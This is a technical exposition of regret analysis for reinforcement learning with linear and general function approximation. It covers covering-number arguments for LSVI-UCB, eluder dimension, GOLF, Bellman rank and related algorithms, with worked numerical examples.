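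Choosing the target function $V$ using the same data as the regression can introduce a large bias. Suppose an action leads to one of 10,000 equally likely states and the learner has taken it 100 times. Let $V$ be 0 at every state reached in those trials and 1 elsewhere. All 100 labels are then 0, although the true expected value is at least 0.99. For a function chosen in advance, with values between 0 and 1, the average label would have a standard error of at most 0.05. The example is extreme, but exploration bonuses also bias the labels downward, because they are smaller at states the learner has already visited.

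Producing this $V$ requires choosing the value of each of the 10,000 states after seeing the data, which means choosing among $2^{10{,}000}$ functions. LSVI-UCB chooses from a much more restricted class of functions, and its analysis depends on measuring the size of that class.

### Covering the value functions

Write $A=\beta^2\Lambda^{-1}$. Apart from the clipping at 0, every value function that the algorithm can produce then has the form

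$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\max_a\Big[w^\top\phi(s,a)+\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top A\,\phi(s,a)}\Big],\,H\Big\}.$$

We call the class of these functions $\mathcal V$. Jin and colleagues show that the fitted weights satisfy $\|w\|\le L$ with $L=2H\sqrt{dK}$. Every eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ is at least 1, so the eigenvalues of $A$ are at most $\beta^2$, and its Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $\sqrt d\,\beta^2$.

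Two members of the class are close if their parameters are close. Clipping and maximising over actions can't increase the distance between two functions, and $|\sqrt x-\sqrt y|\le\sqrt{|x-y|}$, so

$$\sup_s|V_1(s)-V_2(s)|\le\|w_1-w_2\|+\sqrt{\|A_1-A_2\|_F}.$$

To come within $\varepsilon$ of every function in $\mathcal V$, it is enough to cover the weights to accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ and the matrices to accuracy $\varepsilon^2/4$. The earlier bound for covering a ball of weight vectors, applied to the weights and to the matrix as a vector with $d^2$ entries, gives

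$$\log N_\varepsilon\le d\log\Big(1+\frac{4L}{\varepsilon}\Big)+d^2\log\Big(1+\frac{8\sqrt d\,\beta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

(A matrix in the cover may make $\phi^\top A\phi$ negative. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with this by replacing negative values with 0 before taking the root, which leaves the distance bound intact.)

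For $d=10$, the weights contribute 10 parameters and the matrix $A$ contributes 100, so the cover has to account for 110 parameters, compared with 10 for a linear function. Because $A$ is symmetric, only 55 of its entries are free, so 65 parameters would be enough, but the number still grows as $d^2$.

The functions in the cover do not depend on the data. For each such function $\tilde V$, the noise $\eta_\tau(\tilde V)$ has mean zero given the past, and the self-normalised inequality applies. The learner's own function $V$ differs from some $\tilde V$ by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes each noise term by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the norm of the sum by at most $2K\varepsilon$. Allowing a failure probability of $\delta/(HN_\varepsilon)$ for each function and step gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all episodes, steps and functions in $\mathcal V$ at once,

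$$\|S(V)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le\frac H2\sqrt{2\log\frac{HN_\varepsilon}{\delta}+d\log\Big(1+\frac Kd\Big)}+2K\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=H/K$, the discretisation error $2K\varepsilon$ is only $2H$. The finer cover increases $\log N_\varepsilon$ only slightly, because $\log N_\varepsilon$ depends on $\varepsilon$ only through logarithms. Jin and colleagues combine the same two parts with a cruder inequality and get larger constants.

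The sufficient width is this bound plus $\|w_V\|$. For a fixed target, the term $\log N_\varepsilon$ would be absent and the width would be of order $H\sqrt d$. With the cover, $\log N_\varepsilon$ is of order $d^2$ up to logarithms, and the width is of order $Hd$. We need $\beta$ to be at least the width, which itself depends on $\beta$ through the size of the cover. Because $\beta$ enters the width only inside a logarithm, $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dT/\delta)}$ meets this requirement for a large enough constant $c$.

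Let $d=10$, $H=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, with ten million episodes. The width $\beta$ would be about 190 for a fixed target, and the union bound raises it to about 1,075. Counting only the free entries of the matrix would reduce the larger width to about 840. The bonus $\beta/\sqrt m$ falls below 20, the highest possible return, after about 90 effective observations with the fixed-target width and about 2,900 with the width of 1,075.

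Reusing data would not by itself have changed the order of the width. Without the bonus matrix, $\log N_\varepsilon$ would be of order $d$, no larger than the existing determinant term. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses separate covering numbers for the value functions and the bonuses. In a linear MDP, their logarithms are of order $d$ and $d^2$, respectively.

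### From the width to the regret

On the event that the bound holds, the regression error at any state and action is at most $\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. As in the analysis of UCRL-VTR, every $Q_h$ is then at least $Q_h^\star$, and each overestimate is at most $2\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these norms at one step by order $\sqrt{dK}$, and there are $H$ steps, so

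$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\lesssim\beta\cdot H\sqrt{dK}\approx dH\cdot H\sqrt{dK}=\sqrt{d^3H^4K}=\sqrt{d^3H^3T}.$$

With a width of $H\sqrt d$, the same calculation would give $dH^2\sqrt K$, the rate for a linear mixture model with step-dependent transitions. The union bound therefore increases the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and the number of episodes needed by a factor of $d$. For $d=10$ and $H=20$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an average regret of 1 after 160 million episodes instead of 16 million. With all constants included, the bound on average regret drops below 20 only after about two billion episodes.

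The extra $\sqrt d$ comes from this algorithm and its proof. When Jin and colleagues published the bound, their best lower bound, taken from the tabular case, was of order $\sqrt{dH^2T}$, and they left the correct power of $d$ open. LSVI-UCB++, which adapts its regression to the noise, later removed the extra factor.

The guarantee also extends to transitions and rewards that are only approximately linear. If the true transition probabilities are within $\zeta$ of a linear model in total variation, and the rewards are within $\zeta$ of linear ones, a larger bonus keeps the extra regret to order $\zeta dHT$. For $d=10$, $H=20$ and $\zeta=0.001$, the extra regret is about 4 per episode, or a fifth of the highest possible return, ignoring constants and logarithms.

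Jin and colleagues point out that their proof applies the linearity of the transitions only to functions in $\mathcal V$, so it would be enough to assume that those functions have linear expected values. This assumption is weaker, but it must still hold for value functions that include bonuses, which are not linear in $\phi$. Linear Bellman completeness guarantees it only for linear value functions, so it may not hold once bonuses are added.

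### Why a linear mixture model needs no cover

Linear mixture models and linear MDPs differ in which part of the transition model the learner knows. In general, neither class contains the other, as Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2023) note in *Improved Regret for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

| | Linear mixture model | Linear MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Known | $d$ base models | $d$ features of each state and action |
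| Unknown | $d$ weights | $d$ measures over next states |
| Regression inputs | expected values under the base models, which change with $V$ | $\phi(s,a)$, the same for every $V$ |
| Regression coefficients | $\theta^\star$, the same for every $V$ | $w_V$, different for each $V$ |
| Old labels | kept | recomputed in every episode |
| Log covering number of the value functions | not needed | order $d^2$ |
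| Regret with step-dependent transitions | $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ |
| $d$ for a tabular process | $S^2A$ | $SA$ |

The other rows follow from the row on coefficients. In a mixture model, every old label remains a noisy measurement of $\theta^\star$, whereas in a linear MDP, a label measures the coefficients $w_V$ for the value function that produced it. If a next state's estimated value was 20 in an early episode because of its bonus and is now 5, the old label is wrong for the current regression, and the learner has to replace it with one that depends on the data.

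To keep the regression parameter $\theta^\star$ fixed, the learner must average over all next states when computing the regression inputs. LSVI-UCB avoids these averages by relabelling past transitions with the current value estimate, but its analysis needs a union bound over a cover of the possible value functions.

### Splitting the data

The fixed-target argument works again if no transition is used to compute the function that supplies its regression target. In *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient*, Liu, Weisz and colleagues (2023) do this by collecting a fresh batch of episodes with a single policy and dividing it into $H$ groups. The regression at step $h$ uses only group $h$, while its target $V_{h+1}$ is computed from groups $h+1$ to $H$ and from earlier batches. The target is therefore independent of the next states in group $h$, given the policy that collected them, and the width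 returns to order $H\sqrt d$.

Dividing the episodes of LSVI-UCB into groups would not have the same effect. LSVI-UCB changes its policy after every episode, so a next state in one group influences which policy it uses later, and therefore the data in all the other groups. This dependence does not arise when a single policy collects the whole batch.

The batch algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in order $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, against $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ for LSVI-UCB. The ratio of the two bounds is $H^2/(d\varepsilon)$, so for $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$ the batch algorithm has the smaller bound only with more than 400 features. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, since the batch algorithm also changes its policy in small steps and discards old batches. According to Liu and colleagues, it was the first computationally efficient algorithm with the optimal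 dependence on $d$. Earlier algorithms needed only order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but their search for a single optimistic value function was not computationally efficient.

Sherman and colleagues use a two-way split for a harder problem, in which an adversary changes the losses in every episode and the learner observes only the losses it incurs. They hold the policy fixed for a block of episodes, split the block in half, and compute the estimates for each half from the other half. This keeps their estimate of the inverse feature matrix unbiased. Their regret is of order $K^{6/7}$, so the average regret per episode falls far more slowly than it would with regret of order $\sqrt K$. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) goes back to a union bound, applying the covering lemma of Jin and colleagues separately to three classes of value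 functions.

### Switching policies rarely

LSVI-UCB computes a new policy in every episode, although most episodes hardly change the matrices $\Lambda_h$. It could recompute the policy only when one of their determinants has doubled. By the doubling argument used for UCRL-VTR, this affects only the constant in the regret, and each determinant can double at most $d\log_2(1+K/d)$ times. With $d=10$, $H=20$ and ten million episodes, the algorithm would compute fewer than 4,000 policies.

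*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) shows that order $dH\log T$ switches are enough to keep the regret at $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$. It also cites a lower bound showing that any algorithm that switches far fewer than $dH$ times has regret proportional to $T$.

Rare switching does not shrink the cover for LSVI-UCB itself, since each value function still has a weight vector and a matrix. It helps algorithms that take the minimum of the new value function and all earlier ones so that the estimates never rise. A minimum of $l$ functions from $\mathcal V$ has $l$ times as many parameters, and its log covering number is $l$ times as large. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which introduced LSVI-UCB++, calls the resulting factor of $K$ "unacceptable" for a learner that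 updates in every episode. In the example, that learner would have to cover functions with 1.1 billion parameters after ten million observations per step. With fewer than 4,000 updates, the functions have at most 440,000 parameters.

This kind of dependence is easy to mishandle. The first version of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), by Hu and colleagues, constructed its over-optimistic value function incorrectly, so its theorems did not hold. Two other groups found the error. The corrected version uses the rarely switching value function of LSVI-UCB++ and recovers the claimed rate.

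The method extends beyond linear functions. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a deterministic switching rule for general function classes. The rule needs order $dH$ switches, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the class. An earlier rule for linear functions, based on random sampling, needed order $d^2H$.

### Simplifying the bonus

For a general class $\mathcal F$, no matrix summarises the data. The natural bonus at $(s,a)$ is the largest difference between the values there of two functions in $\mathcal F$ that both fit the data well. This bonus depends on every past state-action pair, so describing it can take as many as $T$ points, which makes the union bound useless.

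Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, compute the bonus from a small sample of the data instead. They define the sensitivity of a point $z$ in a dataset $\mathcal Z$ as

$$\max_{f,f'\in\mathcal F}\frac{(f(z)-f'(z))^2}{\sum_{z'\in\mathcal Z}(f(z')-f'(z'))^2},$$

where the maximum is over pairs whose total squared difference on the data is not negligible. It is the largest share of the disagreement between two functions that can fall on this one point. The algorithm keeps each point with a probability $p$ roughly proportional to its sensitivity, and enters $1/p$ copies of the points it keeps. The sampled sum of squared differences then has the right mean for every pair of functions, and with high probability it is close to the full sum for all pairs at once.

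In the tabular case, each of $n$ visits to the same state-action pair has sensitivity $1/n$, so a pair with a million visits contributes about as many distinct draws to the sample as a pair with a hundred. Uniform sampling would need a much larger sample because it tends to miss the rare points that alone distinguish some functions from others.

The sensitivities of all points in a dataset sum to little more than the eluder dimension of $\mathcal F$, which is the length of the longest sequence of inputs at which functions that agreed on the earlier inputs can still disagree. The sample size is at most the eluder dimension times the log covering number of $\mathcal F$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also rounds each sampled point to a point in a finite cover of the state-action pairs, so only a limited number of bonuses are possible. The union bound then proceeds as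 in the linear case.

For linear functions, this general argument gives a sample of order $d^2$ points and a regret of $\sqrt{d^4H^2T}$. The sensitivities in this case are the leverage scores of linear regression, for which sharper tools reduce the sample to order $d$ points. Each point has $d$ coordinates, so the bonus again has about $d^2$ parameters and the regret is $\sqrt{d^3H^2T}$. The power of $H$ is lower than for LSVI-UCB because Wang and colleagues assume that all steps share the same transition probabilities. Subsampling makes the covering argument possible for general classes, but for linear ones it has no advantage over covering the matrix directly.

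### Covers in the algorithms of 2026

Researchers still use the technique, often for learners that estimate more than a value function. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies objectives that no fixed reward can express, such as visiting states as evenly as possible. Its first algorithm works with Yang and Wang's transition model $\phi^\top M\psi$. In each iteration, it collects a batch of episodes, derives a provisional reward from them, and evaluates the current policy by backward regression on the same episodes.

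A confidence set for the matrix $M$ would hold for all value functions and so need no cover, but computing an expected value from $M$ requires summing over every state. Lin and colleagues therefore regress on the values of observed next states, as LSVI-UCB does. This requires a cover of the value functions, with a log covering number of order $d_\phi^2+d_\psi$, where $d_\phi$ and $d_\psi$ are the numbers of features on each side of $M$. They contrast this with the data splitting of Liu and colleagues, which avoids the cover but leaves each regression with only a fraction of the batch.

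Their batch algorithm fixes each policy before collecting the episodes that evaluate it, so the union bound does not have to cover the policies. When a learner reuses old episodes, its policy depends on them, and if the policy is not greedy, the value function averages over the policy's actions instead of taking a maximum. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore also covers the policies, whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of linear scores. If two sets of scores differ by at most $\nu$, the action probabilities differ by at most $2\nu$ in total, so a cover of the scores is also a cover of the policies. The paper combines this cover with a cover of the estimated action values to cover the value functions. The construction works for both ordinary value functions and those that measure the policy's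 entropy, which is the randomness of its actions.

Learned rewards also make the targets depend on the data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, train a learner to imitate an expert and revise the reward function after every episode. Before each new episode, the learner recomputes both parts of every old label, the reward and the value of the next state. The bounds again include covering numbers.

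## Confidence sets for general function classes

For linear models, one matrix both defines the confidence ellipsoid and limits how often the learner can encounter an input it is uncertain about. General classes have no such matrix, and the subsampled bonus of Wang and colleagues still requires a union bound over every possible bonus. The alternative is to drop the bonus and work directly with the set of plausible functions, as the original form of UCRL-VTR does. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) provided the two tools this requires, a rule for which functions to keep and a measure of how long the remaining functions can keep giving different predictions.

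### Which functions to keep

Their setting is a one-step problem. The learner chooses an input $x_i$ and observes $y_i=f^\star(x_i)+\eta_i$, where $f^\star$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal F$. The noise $\eta_i$ has mean zero given the past, and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. Fix a function $f$ and write $g=f-f^\star$. Expanding the squares gives

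$$\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-\sum_i(f^\star(x_i)-y_i)^2=\sum_ig(x_i)^2-2\sum_ig(x_i)\eta_i .$$

An exponential martingale like the one in the linear analysis shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the noise term $2\sum_ig(x_i)\eta_i$ never exceeds $\tfrac12\sum_ig(x_i)^2+4\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)$. So if a function's total squared distance from $f^\star$ on the data is more than $8\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)$, it fits the data worse than $f^\star$ does.

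A union bound over a cover of $\mathcal F$ extends this to all functions at once, including the least-squares fit $\hat f$, which never fits worse than $f^\star$. So with high probability $f^\star$ stays in the confidence set

$$\Big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2\le\beta\Big\},\qquad\beta\approx8\sigma^2\log\frac{N(\mathcal F,\alpha)}{\delta},$$

where the approximation leaves out a discretisation term that is small for small $\alpha$. With $d$ linear features, $\log N$ is of order $d$, and $\beta$ has the same order as the squared width of the ellipsoid.

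### The eluder dimension

Any two functions in the set nearly agree on the past inputs, but they may still disagree elsewhere. An input $x$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if there are two functions $f,f'\in\mathcal F$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad f(x)-f'(x)>\varepsilon .$$

The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, every input is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it.

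For linear functions of two features, let $u=(u_1,u_2)$ be the difference between two weight vectors. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ form an independent sequence of length two. No third input of length at most 1 can follow, because near-agreement on the first two means $u_1^2+u_2^2\le\varepsilon^2$, and the two functions then differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at any such input. Sequences that start with short inputs can be longer. Each of $(0.1,0)$, $(0.2,0)$, $(0.4,0)$ and $(0.8,0)$ is independent of the ones before it, because two functions can nearly agree on the earlier inputs and still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at an input twice as long as the last. If the weights are bounded, the number of such doublings is at most about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the eluder dimension of $d$ linear features is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

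A class can be small and still have a large eluder dimension. Suppose there are 1,000 slot machines and 1,000 candidate functions, where $f_i$ predicts a reward of 1 from machine $i$ and 0 from all the others. For each $i < 1000$, $f_i$ and $f_{1000}$ agree on machines 1 to $i-1$ and disagree on machine $i$, so machines 1 to 999 form an eluder sequence, even though the logarithm of the number of functions is only 6.9. A learner can predict the rewards of randomly chosen machines well from the start by always predicting 0, but to get the reward it has to search for the right machine. Russo and Van Roy's version has a machine for every number between 0 and 1, and no algorithm ever finds the machine with reward 1. The covering number alone therefore cannot bound regret.

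### The counting argument

Suppose that whenever the learner reaches a new input $x_k$, the squared differences between any two functions in its current confidence set sum to at most $B$ over the earlier inputs. By the triangle inequality, $B=4\beta$ is enough. Then the confidence set contains two functions that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at $x_k$ for at most $(B/\varepsilon^2+1)\,d$ values of $k$, where $d=\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$.

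To see this, take $L=\lfloor B/\varepsilon^2\rfloor+1$ empty bins. Each time such a disagreement occurs, put the new input into a bin whose contents it is $\varepsilon$-independent of. Such a bin always exists. Otherwise, the two functions that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at the new input would have a total squared difference above $\varepsilon^2$ on every bin, and hence above $L\varepsilon^2>B$ over all bins, which is impossible. The contents of each bin form an eluder sequence, so each bin holds at most $d$ inputs and the $L$ bins hold at most $Ld$.

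For $B=100$ and an eluder dimension of 10, disagreements larger than 1 can occur at most 1,010 times and disagreements larger than 0.1 at most 100,010 times. Equivalently, the $t$-th largest disagreement is at most $\sqrt{dB/(t-d)}$ for $t>d$. Summing over $n$ inputs gives a total of at most about

$$dC+2\sqrt{dBn},$$

where $C$ is the largest possible difference between two functions. The elliptical potential lemma gave a bound of the same order for linear models. The counting argument needs no matrix.

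### The general theorem for UCRL-VTR

To apply this to transition models, Ayoub and colleagues treat the value function as part of the input. Each model $P$ defines a function

$$f_P(s,a,v)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ ranges over the optimal value functions of all models in the class. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of these functions and $d=\dim_E(\mathcal F,\alpha)$ with $\alpha=1/(KH)$. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

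$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\le\alpha+dH+4\sqrt{d\,\beta_KK(H-1)}+H\sqrt{2K(H-1)\log(1/\delta)},$$

with $\beta_K\approx2H^2\log(2N(\mathcal F,\alpha)/\delta)$. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3K\cdot d\cdot\log N}$.

Of the two complexity terms, the log covering number sets the width of the confidence set, because the learner must guard against every model that might fit the noise better than the true one does. The eluder dimension limits how often models in the set can give different predictions at the next state, action and value function. For linear mixtures both terms are of order $d$, the number of weights, which gives the earlier rate $d\sqrt{H^3K}$.

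For a class of a million candidate models with an eluder dimension of 10, $H=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on average regret falls below 20, the highest possible return, after about 130,000 episodes. Having a million times as many models would increase the leading term by only about 30%, but raising the eluder dimension to 1,000 would increase it tenfold.

This theorem's proof counts data from the current episode too early. For linear mixtures, the doubling argument fixed this error. For general classes, adding $H^3$ to $B$ in the counting argument fixes it, since fewer than $H$ steps are missing and each contributes at most $H^2$. The rate stays the same if $\log N$ is at least of order $H$.

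A regret bound of order $\sqrt K$ allows a learner to keep playing bad episodes forever, as long as they become rare. Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, rule this out with a variant of UCRL-VTR that sorts its observations into levels by how much the predictions of the models still in the confidence set differ. With high probability, and for every $\varepsilon$ at once, the number of episodes with suboptimality above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $H^3d\log N/\varepsilon^2$. The policies therefore converge to an optimal one, and the regret has the same rate as before.

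### GOLF

GOLF (global optimism based on local fitting), which Jin and colleagues introduced in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, maintains a set of value functions instead of models. The learner has a class $\mathcal F_h$ for each step $h$ that contains $Q_h^\star$, and a second class $\mathcal G_h$ that contains $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ for every $f_{h+1}\in\mathcal F_{h+1}$. The two classes may be the same. For a prediction $g$ and a candidate $f_{h+1}$ that supplies the targets, the loss at step $h$ is

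$$\mathcal L_h(g,f_{h+1})=\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(g(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2,$$

where the sum is over all transitions observed so far at that step. An episode has three stages.

1. From the current set, the learner chooses the list $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$ with the highest predicted return $V_{f_1}(s_1)$.
2. It plays the greedy policy of that list for one episode and stores the transitions.
3. It rebuilds the set, keeping every list $f$ that satisfies, at all steps $h$,
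$$\mathcal L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})-\min_{g\in\mathcal G_h}\mathcal L_h(g,f_{h+1})\le\beta .$$

For a given $f_{h+1}$, fitted Q-iteration sets $f_h$ to the exact minimiser of the loss, whereas GOLF keeps every $f_h$ whose loss is close to the minimum.

Subtracting the loss of the best fit solves the double-sampling problem without a second sample. In the earlier coin example, minimising the squared temporal-difference error selected the wrong values $\tfrac34$ for heads, $\tfrac14$ for tails and $\tfrac12$ for the start. At the first step, these values have an expected squared error of $\tfrac1{16}$ per episode, but no prediction does better on the same targets, so the excess loss is zero. At the second step, their error is again $\tfrac1{16}$, but the best fit has no error. The wrong values therefore accumulate an excess loss of $\tfrac1{16}$ per episode, and GOLF discards them after about $16\beta$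 episodes. The true values have an expected squared error of $\tfrac14$ at the first step, but the best fit to their targets has the same error up to sampling noise, so they stay in the set.

### A union bound without bonuses

For a candidate $f$ and an observed transition $i$ at step $h$, let $X_i$ be the squared error of $f_h$ minus the squared error of $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$, both on the label $r+V_{f_{h+1}}(s')$. Given the past, $X_i$ has mean $(f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1})^2(s_i,a_i)$, and its variance is at most a constant times this mean. If $f$ is in the set, then $\sum_iX_i\le\beta$. This is where completeness matters: since $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ belongs to $\mathcal G_h$, the best fit in $\mathcal G_h$ has no larger loss. Freedman's inequality, a version of Bernstein's for dependent data, then shows that every $f$ in the set has a small Bellman error on the past data,

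$$\sum_i\big(f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}\big)^2(s_i,a_i)\lesssim\beta .$$

This must hold for all candidates at once, because the learner's choice of $f$ depends on the data. $X_i$ depends on $f$ only through the pair $(f_h,f_{h+1})$, and both functions come from classes fixed before the first episode, so a union bound over a cover of these pairs is enough. A second union bound, over $\mathcal G_h$ with the fixed target $V^\star_{h+1}$, ensures that $Q^\star$ stays in the set.

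GOLF achieves optimism only by choosing the function in its confidence set with the highest predicted return. Because it never modifies the candidate functions, it avoids the log covering number of order $d^2$ that the bonuses cause in LSVI-UCB. It also needs a weaker form of completeness than the bonus-based algorithm of Wang and colleagues, which requires the class to contain $\mathcal TV$ for every bounded function $V$.

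The published theorem uses the covering number of whole lists $(f_1,\dots,f_H)$, and the logarithm of this number can be $H$ times as large as the logarithm for a single step. The paper's comparison with linear algorithms omits this factor of $H$, and counting pairs instead of whole lists justifies the omission.

### Bellman eluder dimension and Bellman rank

To get from small Bellman errors under the earlier policies to small ones under the current policy $\pi_k$, Jin and colleagues apply the eluder idea to distributions. A distribution $\nu$ over states and actions is $\varepsilon$-independent of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some Bellman error $\delta=f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ satisfies

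$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[\delta]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad\big|\mathbb E_\nu[\delta]\big|>\varepsilon .$$

The Bellman eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of independent distributions, defined as before and maximised over the steps $h$. The distributions can be those that the greedy policies of members of $\mathcal F$ induce, or they can be single state-action pairs. The regret bound holds with whichever choice gives the smaller dimension $d$. The same counting argument, applied to averages instead of single inputs, gives

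$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\lesssim H^2\sqrt{d\,K\log N},$$

where $N$ is the covering number of $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ together. (The paper has $H$ in place of $H^2$ because it scales the rewards to sum to at most 1.) In a linear MDP both $d$ and $\log N$ are of the order of the number of features. The regret is then smaller than that of LSVI-UCB by a factor of the square root of that number. In a table, however, both terms are of order $SA$, so the regret grows like $SA$, although the optimal rate grows only like $\sqrt{SA}$.

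Under completeness with $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$, the Bellman eluder dimension is never larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, because each Bellman error is a difference between two members of $\mathcal F$. It can be far smaller. In an example adapted from the paper, none of 1,000 slot machines ever pays. Candidate $i$ predicts 1 for machine $i$ and $\tfrac12$ for the others, and one more candidate correctly predicts 0 everywhere. The false candidates disagree with one another in so many ways that the eluder dimension is at least 999. But each is wrong by at least $\tfrac12$ on every machine, so any few pulls give evidence against all of them, and the Bellman eluder dimension is at most 4.

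Bellman rank is an older measure, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Make a matrix with one row for each candidate $f$, one column for each greedy policy $\pi_{f'}$, and the average Bellman error of $f$ under $\pi_{f'}$ as the entry. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of this matrix over all steps. For a linear MDP with linear candidates, $f_h$ and $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ are both linear in $\phi$, with weights $w$ and $w'$, and

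$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}\big]=\big\langle w-w',\,\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)]\big\rangle ,$$

so the rank is at most the number of features. A problem with Bellman rank $d$ has a Bellman eluder dimension of order $d$ up to a logarithm, by the same determinant argument as for the elliptical potential lemma. The converse fails, since the Bellman rank of the slot-machine example is 1,000.

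OLIVE, Jiang and colleagues' algorithm for low Bellman rank, does not need completeness. It plays an optimistic candidate's policy for many episodes and averages the signed Bellman errors, each of which can be estimated without bias from a single next state. If the average is small at every step, OLIVE stops and returns the policy. Otherwise it picks a step where the average is large and discards every candidate with a large average error there. For each step, the distributions at which it discards candidates form an independent sequence, so there are at most $dH+1$ rounds. By Jin and colleagues' analysis, OLIVE needs about $dH$ times as many episodes as GOLF to find a good policy (200 times for $d=10$ and $H=20$), and it has no regret bound that grows more slowly than $K$.

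Wu and colleagues note that neither the Bellman eluder dimension nor Bellman rank covers learners that fit a transition model. UCRL-VTR therefore still needs its own theorem. A later analysis of GOLF replaces the Bellman eluder dimension with coverability, a property of the environment.

### Searching the set

GOLF's first stage maximises $V_{f_1}(s_1)$ over lists of functions that constrain one another at every step. Jin and colleagues state that no efficient method exists for this maximisation in general, and the corresponding search in OLIVE is NP-hard in the worst case. LSVI-UCB's bonuses increase the regret bound, but they let the learner compute its policy one step at a time.

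Zhu, Wang and Lee (2023), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound*, return to bonuses for general classes and recompute the policy only when the number of episodes has doubled. Their algorithm solves order $H\log K$ regressions, where earlier bonus-based ones solve at least order $HK$. For $H=20$ and ten million episodes, that is a few hundred instead of 200 million. They replace the eluder dimension with the surprise bound, the smallest constant $L$ such that

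$$\big(f(s,a)-f'(s,a)\big)^2\le L\;\mathbb E_\pi\big[(f(s_h,a_h)-f'(s_h,a_h))^2\big]$$

for all pairs of functions, all states, actions and steps, and all policies $\pi$. They argue that the eluder dimension is too pessimistic because it considers the worst possible history. But their own condition is very demanding. It has to hold even for a policy that always takes the same action, so in a table with two actions and unrestricted values no finite $L$ exists.

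### Exponentially large eluder dimensions

Few nonlinear classes are known to have a small eluder dimension. For rewards of the form $1-\max\{0,\langle x,\theta\rangle\}$, which a single neuron can represent, the eluder dimension grows exponentially with the number of coordinates of $x$. Yet Foster and Rakhlin show that another algorithm has regret polynomial in that number, because these rewards are concave. So when the eluder dimension is large, this method of proof fails, but the problem may still be easy.

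Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that the same can happen with logistic models, which predict a probability $1/(1+e^{-\langle a,\theta\rangle})$ from an action $a$ of length at most 1 and weights $\theta$ of length at most $S$. Where the curve is flat, models with very different weights all predict probabilities close to zero, so agreement on past actions says little about the next one. The lower bound concerns the class of expected excess losses, which measure how much worse each model predicts than the true one. Let $b=\min\{\lfloor S\rfloor,d-1\}$. For $S\ge4$ and $d\ge2$, there are sets of actions and weights for which the eluder dimension of this class is at least

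$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\,e^{\,b/4300}.$$

The constant 4,300 is large because the formula has to hold from $S=4$ upwards. The more general theorem behind it gives an exponent of about $S/40$ when $S$ is large and $d-1\ge S$. For $S=1{,}000$ and $d=1{,}001$, this makes the eluder dimension at least $10^{10}$. For $S=10$, which allows click rates as low as about 1 in 22,000, the lower bound is smaller than $d$, so it gives no cause for concern. The theorem proves exponential growth but does not show that the eluder dimension is large for logistic models of ordinary size. Counting only models that are already close to the true one avoids the growth, and Bakhtiari and colleagues use this to prove bounds that improve when the best achievable cost is small.

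### Planning for the worst transitions

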